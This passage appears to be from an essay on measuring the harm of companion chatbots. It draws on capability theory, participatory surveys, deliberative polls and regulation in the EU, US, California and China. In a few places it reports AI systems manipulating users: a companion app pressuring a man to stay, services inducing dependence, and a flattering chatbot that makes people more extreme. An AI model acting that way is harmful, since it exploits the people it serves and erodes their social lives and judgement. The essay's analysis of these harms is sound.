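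*Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023), a report from California Polytechnic State University, proposes a less ambitious tool, the Human Impact Scorecard. An evaluator starts from a broad list of capabilities, selects those that matter for the AI system's purpose, and chooses a metric for each, either a number or a description. The report's examples are a hospital choosing between two programs that detect eye disease, a firm that predicts reoffending, and an agency buying face recognition. In all three, most of the people affected are not the users. One expert told Jenkins and Nericcio that no one can say that a given kind of output will cause a given kind of damage. They respond by narrowing the question, for example from medicine to one type of skin cancer with a well-understood prognosis. Companionship has no equivalent of a prognosis, so a scorecard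 for Ana's chatbot would need data from surveys or tests of its users.

| Method | Does it capture capability? | Cost | Comparability | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Captures what people believe they can do | Low | Good, if everyone gets the same questions | Survey only satisfied users |
| Count of deprivations | Depends on the indicators | Low once the data exist | Good, with the same cut-offs | Argue for lenient cut-offs |
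| Test without the system | Yes, for one skill, if people try | High | Good within one skill | Choose a skill that users keep |
| Agency benchmark | No, it captures the system's replies | Very low | Good between chatbots | Train on the marking scheme |
| Measure of power | Yes in theory, given a model of the person's life | Very high | Only with the same model and goals | Favour goals the product serves |
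| Scorecard | Depends on the metrics | Varies | Within one field of use | Leave out awkward metrics |

### Data that would tell Ana from Ben

The chatbot company's detailed records of Ana and Ben look the same. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this problem for learning. Experiments can measure whether people form new abilities, but only on a small scale, while usage logs cover many more people but don't show what they have learned. Logs are limited in the same way for friendship, because they can show that someone uses the chatbot for 14 hours a week but not who would come if that person rang.

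The closest equivalent to a test without AI would be to ask Ana and Ben each to arrange an evening with two friends within two weeks. The researcher would pay for dinner to give them a reason to try, and record how many people they asked and how many came. Ben would probably manage it with a couple of messages, while Ana might ask six people and find none free. The researcher should repeat the test over a couple of months, because old friends may turn up once out of curiosity. Repeating it would also show how quickly Ana can rebuild her friendships.

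If Ana failed the test, she might also have failed it before she used the chatbot. So the researcher would need to test people when they sign up and again a year later, and do the same with a randomly chosen group who had to wait that year for access. Suppose 10% of those who waited couldn't arrange an evening, compared with 15% of those with the chatbot. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 680 people in each group, and more to allow for dropouts. It should also follow up people who quit the chatbot, because they may have quit after losing the most or because they had friends to go back to.

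Such a trial would show how much more common the chatbot makes situations like Ana's, but not whether it caused hers. Finding that out would require a dated record of her invitations, refusals and hours of use, to see whether her friends stopped asking before or after she began staying in. An independent researcher could collect this record with her consent. She would have good reason not to give it to the company, which could use it to work out when she was most alone.

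## Who decides what counts as harm

Suppose such a trial found that a companion chatbot leaves five more users per hundred unable to arrange an evening with friends. Someone would still have to decide whether that is harm, how to weigh it against the comfort other users get, and how rarely a person can see her friends before she counts as deprived. A philosopher, a company, a panel of users, a legislature and a court could all claim this role, and they would probably decide differently.

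### Sen and Nussbaum on lists

Capability theorists have argued for decades about who should decide, because their measure needs a list of the capabilities that matter. Sen has never supplied a definitive one. He explains in *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005) that the right list and weights depend on what people want to use them for, and that a list from pure theory leaves citizens no say in what belongs on it. He rejects any list that nobody can add to and that public discussion cannot change, and in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004) he compares making one to building a "mausoleum". He has still often named capabilities that deserve attention, such as being well nourished, moving about and taking part in public life.

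Sen uses "public reasoning" to mean open argument about what to value, in which people from other countries can also raise objections. Counting votes isn't enough. He criticises measures that hide their weights. Market income, for example, gives priority to market prices without anyone having argued for it. A regulator would make the same mistake by measuring Ana and Ben's welfare only by the $150 they would want for giving up their chatbot.

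Sen also thinks that no list of capabilities could cover everything that matters. In his example, Natasha has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities order her to go out, she does what she would have done anyway, but they have still violated what Sen calls the process aspect of her freedom. He says that capabilities can't deal with this aspect adequately. People who decide what counts as harm therefore need to consider harm to this aspect of freedom separately, for example when a companion app pressures a man to stay even though he would have stayed anyway.

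Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, replies that Sen's appeal to freedom is too vague to guide anyone. Some freedoms limit others, as when a factory's freedom to pollute limits its neighbours' freedom to enjoy clean surroundings. Some are trivial, such as the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet. A motorcyclist might pay a lot for that freedom, and many citizens would pay little for their right to vote, but Nussbaum considers the vote a fundamental entitlement. She therefore needs a way to rank freedoms that doesn't depend on what people would pay for them.

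Nussbaum therefore defends a definite list of ten capabilities, which she has revised and expects to revise again. She keeps the items general so that each country's citizens, legislature and courts can work out the details. The list protects opportunities without requiring anyone to use them, so the Amish can support the right to vote while believing that they shouldn't vote. She thinks the list is justified everywhere, but she doesn't think this entitles one state to impose it on another.

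The two positions are closer than they seem. Nussbaum includes friendship on her list of capabilities, but she lets each society set the minimum level of each one, so a society would decide whether one evening a month with friends is enough. Sen would leave the choice of capabilities to public discussion as well, but he expects people to give reasons for what they leave out.

### Arguments for each side

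The best argument for Sen's position appeals to both legitimacy and local knowledge. Rules about companion apps restrict what adults may do in their own homes, so those adults should be able to contest the reasons for the rules. They also know things that a theorist doesn't. For example, a night-shift nurse can explain why she turns to a chatbot, while a philosopher with a busy social life might not understand her reasons.

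Nussbaum's position protects people from majorities and from their own low expectations. Most voters may never have used a companion app and may find it embarrassing that anyone does, so they could ban something the housebound man depends on. A panel of contented users, whose preferences may have adapted, could make the opposite mistake and decide that isolation doesn't matter. Nussbaum thinks educating girls would be justified even in a country that didn't value it, and points out that Gandhi and Martin Luther King made justified demands long before most people accepted them.

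Claassen (2011), in *Making Capability Lists*, sides with the philosophers. He denies that they bypass democracy and argues that their position respects it more. This is plausible if a philosopher's list is a proposal that voters can amend or ignore. But a regulator who adopts the list without consulting anyone does bypass voters. Claassen also notes that, ironically, philosophers who cautiously tie their lists to real public debates may attract more political criticism for doing so.

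In *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities*, Byskov (2017) replies that Claassen's side overestimates how much theory selecting capabilities requires, though he accepts that democrats can learn from the problems philosophers raise. He wants philosophy to strengthen democratic processes instead of making philosophers' lists more democratic.

Sen's position is also circular. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen can't avoid assumptions about what is good for people, because he didn't use deliberation to conclude that deliberation is valuable. People also need certain capabilities to take part in deliberation, such as education and the freedom to speak, and Sen can't let the public decide that these don't matter without undermining the procedure he trusts. Even his view therefore seems to require a short list of protected capabilities.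 The list would probably include the ability to form one's own judgement, which some AI systems may weaken.

Ingrid Robeyns proposed a middle way in 2003, in a study of gender inequality in Western societies. Instead of endorsing one list for all purposes, she set five criteria for drawing up a list. Applied to companion chatbots, they would require an evaluator to:

1. State the list openly and defend it.
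2. Explain the method that produced it.
3. Fit it to its context, so that a list for a legal standard may differ from one for a philosophical debate.
4. Draw up an ideal list before cutting it down to what is feasible or measurable, so that everyone can see what was cut.
5. Include every important element, and none that others already cover.

The fourth criterion is especially useful because a company that measures only mood and sleep, since friendship is hard to test, would have to disclose that friendship was on its first list.

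A procedure for choosing the list doesn't settle how to combine people's views about weights. By the earlier scores for friendship and relaxation, Ana's old life is better than her present one if friendship has a weight above 0.375. Suppose that on a panel of 100 people, 60 give friendship a weight of 0.3 and 40 give it 0.7. If they vote on whether Ana is worse off, they decide by 60 to 40 that she isn't. If they average their weights instead, friendship gets 0.46, which means she is worse off. The two rules produce opposite verdicts from the same opinions, so whoever chooses the rule helps decide what counts as harm.

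### Applying the debate to AI

*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) brought capability theorists' criticism of resources as a measure of justice into computer science. Lundgard separates a principle's measure, which is the benefit people should share, from its rule, which specifies how they should share it. In "equal predictive accuracy", for example, accuracy is the measure and equality is the rule. Machine learning fairness researchers often treat unfairness as a misallocation of resources. Lundgard argues that this can disadvantage disabled people in the way capability theorists have long described. The distinction between measure and rule also applies to harm, because a law that gives every user the same time limit equalises a resource rather than what users are able to do.

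Lundgard proposes applying the capability approach through a participatory and democratic process. One criterion he discusses is whether the public can understand and verify a measure. This seriously limits the choice of measures, because panel members can argue about whether someone has friends to call on, but few could check the measure of power that averages over all of that person's possible goals.

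*Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu et al., 2021) goes further and lets the affected community define the capabilities that count. Its framework, PACT, treats community members as partners whose views take priority throughout a project. The paper rejects the idea that an AI system does good whenever it increases the total benefit. A total doesn't show who gained, can hide violations of people's rights, and relies on preferences that people might not have in better circumstances. In the paper's example of a COVID-19 contact-tracing app, the benefit to public health could be enormous, but the loss of privacy could harm some groups much more than others.

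PACT suits a project with an identifiable community, such as a village that wants help with its water supply. A companion app, though, may have millions of users in dozens of countries who have never met. People who have quit may know most about its harms, but they are no longer users. A company could also consult its most enthusiastic subscribers and claim to be following the community's wishes. Someone therefore has to decide who belongs to the community before anyone consults it.

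### What people said when researchers asked them

For *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 295 Americans without specialist knowledge, recruiting them online and aiming for equal numbers from five ethnic groups and two age groups. Participants read about an AI system resembling today's chatbots and a much more capable one five to ten years in the future. They listed tasks for both and chose the one that AI would change most. They then described the benefits of using AI for that task, the harms from misuse and poor performance, and the benefits and harms of nobody developing that use, before saying whether developers should go ahead.

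For some of the main harms, the table shows how many participants named each one and which welfare measure seems best suited to detect it.

| Harm | From misuse or unintended effects | From poor performance | Measure most likely to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and psychological effects | 35.3% | 26.4% | Subjective well-being or capabilities |
| Economic impact | 32.5% | 33.6% | Consumption |
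| Physical effects | 16.9% | 29.8% | Functionings, such as health |
| Impeded development and learning | 12.9% | 12.5% | Capabilities |

No single measure covers everything these people worried about. Manipulation, which 12.9% mentioned as a result of misuse, may not count as harm under any of the three measures if it fails. Only 2.4% mentioned social isolation as a result of misuse, but people were thinking about all kinds of AI, including medical tools. When the researchers asked about the benefits of going without the AI, 13.2% mentioned more contact with other people and 26.4% mentioned less dependence on technology. One person opposed AI that does the grocery shopping because shopping gets people out of the house and among others.

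In the end, 83% of participants thought developers should go ahead. This opinion was most closely related to how bad they thought it would be if nobody developed the use, and less closely to the harms of developing it. A consultation that only asks people to list risks would therefore miss much of what matters to them. One participant hoped AI would help lonely people and thought that without it they would miss a chance to deal with their loneliness, which is also the best argument for the housebound man's chatbot.

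Mun and colleagues surveyed people from one country who do online studies for money, and the participants never discussed their answers with each other. Three researchers sorted about a quarter of the answers into categories, and GPT-4 sorted the rest. GPT-4's agreement with the researchers ranged from 0.51 to 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The study demonstrated the method, and nothing suggests that it changed a product or a rule.

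In 2023, for *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles an AI assistant should follow. Participants used the website Polis to write 1,127 short statements and cast 38,252 votes on each other's. The organisers turned the widely supported statements into a set of principles that overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic later added a principle about respecting disability rights to its Claude 3 models, crediting this research.

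The public's principles left out statements that groups of participants disagreed on, including one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The same disagreement arises over whether a chatbot should refuse to keep Ben talking at midnight. A method that keeps only what most people support can produce useful principles, but it may leave unsettled the cases where people most need a decision.

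OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare possible replies from its models, and checked their choices against its Model Spec. The company reported that people mostly agreed with the document. It changed some passages where they didn't, but OpenAI itself chose which disagreements to act on.

Meta has used deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people answer a survey, read briefing material, discuss it in small moderated groups, question experts, and then answer the same survey again. In 2023 it held one on AI chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities thought it was acceptable for chatbots to behave in a human-like way as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. This amounts to an informed-preference standard, which wouldn't protect Ana, because she has always known she was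 talking to a machine. A poll also can't show how the same people would answer after a year with a human-like companion.

### How the law already defines harm

Legislators have already decided some of these questions, mostly without asking which welfare measure they were using. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the system leads people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

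The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They recognise physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and they direct authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The guidelines don't bind the courts. The Act thus combines several measures of harm. It assesses the influence by what a person would have decided with her judgement intact, which is close to informed preference, and the result mainly by her health (a functioning) and her finances (a resource). Process harm alone doesn't trigger the ban.

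In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices. Under a test that Congress wrote into law in 1994, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh it.

Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, substantial injury usually means a loss of money or a risk to health or safety, and emotional harm is ordinarily not enough. A small loss to many people can be substantial. This is mainly a consumption measure, with health and safety added. The second condition gives a lot of weight to people's choices, because the law generally expects consumers to look after themselves if they can. A company could argue that Ana could have closed her account any evening. The FTC could reply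 that the app took advantage of an obstacle to free choice, such as her habit or a misleading plea to stay, but the agency would still have to show a substantial injury. Congress also barred the FTC from relying mainly on general public policy, which limits how far officials can act on their own view of a good life.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI system if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue. The law mostly protects life, health and accurate beliefs, and an operator that follows these rules can still offer an adult like Ana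 as much company as she wants.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 told providers not to design services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence, and it required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The draft comes closest to a capability measure, because it treats a life with other people as worth protecting even if users are content. But a government can also use an official view of healthy relationships to control people who want to live differently, and users in China have few ways to contest that view.

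| Rule | Harm it recognises | Closest welfare measure | Ana's lost friendships |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Significant harm that follows from impaired judgement | Informed preference and functionings | Covered only if manipulation caused them and the harm is significant |
| US unfairness test | Substantial injury that users can't avoid and benefits don't outweigh | Consumption, health and safety | Probably not covered |
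| California SB 243 | Suicide risk, deception, risks to minors | Functionings and accurate beliefs | Not covered directly |
| China's December 2025 draft | Dependence and replaced social contact, among others | Capabilities and functionings | Closest to being covered |

None of these rules depends on Ana's reported satisfaction or her $150. Legislators seem to have concluded that users' approval and willingness to pay are too weak as evidence, at least where health or manipulation is involved.

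### Objections to deciding by deliberation

If the public deliberated about the gaps in these rules, powerful interests could shape the result. A company that pays for a forum may choose the question, write the briefing material and decide what to do with the answer. Critics have called some projects funded by technology companies "democracy-washing", as Lazar and Manuali (2025) note in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They set that charge aside and ask whether the projects would serve democracy even if everyone meant well.

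Lazar and Manuali find that the record of AI in democracy is mixed. They argue that where people have unequal power and deeply disagree, AI systems shouldn't replace fair and transparent procedures for reconciling interests, or automate parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves. They would keep large language models, the technology behind chatbots, out of formal decisions but use them to help people find information, organise and hold leaders to account. Someone whose view is missing from an AI-written consensus may not even find out, whereas a voter who loses knows it and can campaign for a different result next time.

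Small forums can also miss the people who rely most on chatbots. Citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members. If one adult in fifty relied on a chatbot for most of their company, a randomly chosen assembly of 50 would have a 36% chance of including no such person, and one of 150 would include three on average. Organisers could reserve seats for heavy users and for people who have quit, but they would then be deciding before the discussion began which experiences matter.

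A forum also disbands when it finishes, whereas lasting political groups can bargain, check that others keep their promises and try again after a defeat. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* describes how doctors, scientists, patients and donors' families in the United States argued for a decade over the formula that allocates kidneys for transplant. They had different interests and ideas of fairness, and not everyone liked the result, but most could accept it. Users of companion apps have no comparable organisation. Those who have lost touch with other people may have the strongest case for protection, but they may also be the least likely to organise and so have the least influence.

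Forums can still be useful. People in the kidney debate had a concrete formula to argue about, and a panel could supply something similar, such as a proposed minimum for social contact, for user groups, companies and legislators to dispute. But it would be wrong to treat the panel's answer as the public's final decision.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI systems should have a larger role in deliberation. Ordinary deliberation requires venues, trained moderators and payments to participants, so it reaches few people. AI systems could translate for users whom an assembly in one language would exclude, summarise thousands of comments and prompt people to examine their reasons, all at little extra cost per person. In one experiment the paper cites, a chatbot asked people to explain their views but gave them no new arguments.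 Participants' views became less extreme, and they felt no less in control of their opinions. In another experiment, suggested rewordings improved political conversations without changing anyone's position on the issue.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland accept that this evidence comes from carefully designed settings and doesn't show that such systems work reliably elsewhere. They want AI to find agreement among statements that people have written, and warn against having it generate the consensus itself. Some projects already do this. In *Generative Social Choice*, which Lazar and Manuali describe, GPT-4 wrote new statements to represent participants' opinions. On abortion policy, 84% of participants said their assigned statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally. That is impressive as a summary, but people can feel well represented without having considered anyone else's reasons.

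Using AI also makes the process circular if the question is whether AI harms its users. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland report that people who talk to a flattering chatbot become more certain and more extreme while considering it unbiased. They also cite research in which AI-written summaries underrepresented minority views and changed with the order of the comments. If a company's own assistant summarised what users thought of its companion app and left out the few who said they had lost their friends, the panel might conclude that nobody had. The panel's members may also use the app themselves, and it may already have influenced how much company they consider normal.

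Organisers can reduce this risk without giving up the technology. They can use a system that the company under discussion doesn't control, shuffle the comments and summarise them again, and have people read a random sample. If 5% of 2,000 comments express a view, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one of them, so readers can check whether the summary mentions that view. This check can't find the views of people who never commented. To hear from someone like Ana, organisers would have to find her and ask about her old life as well as whether she is happy now.
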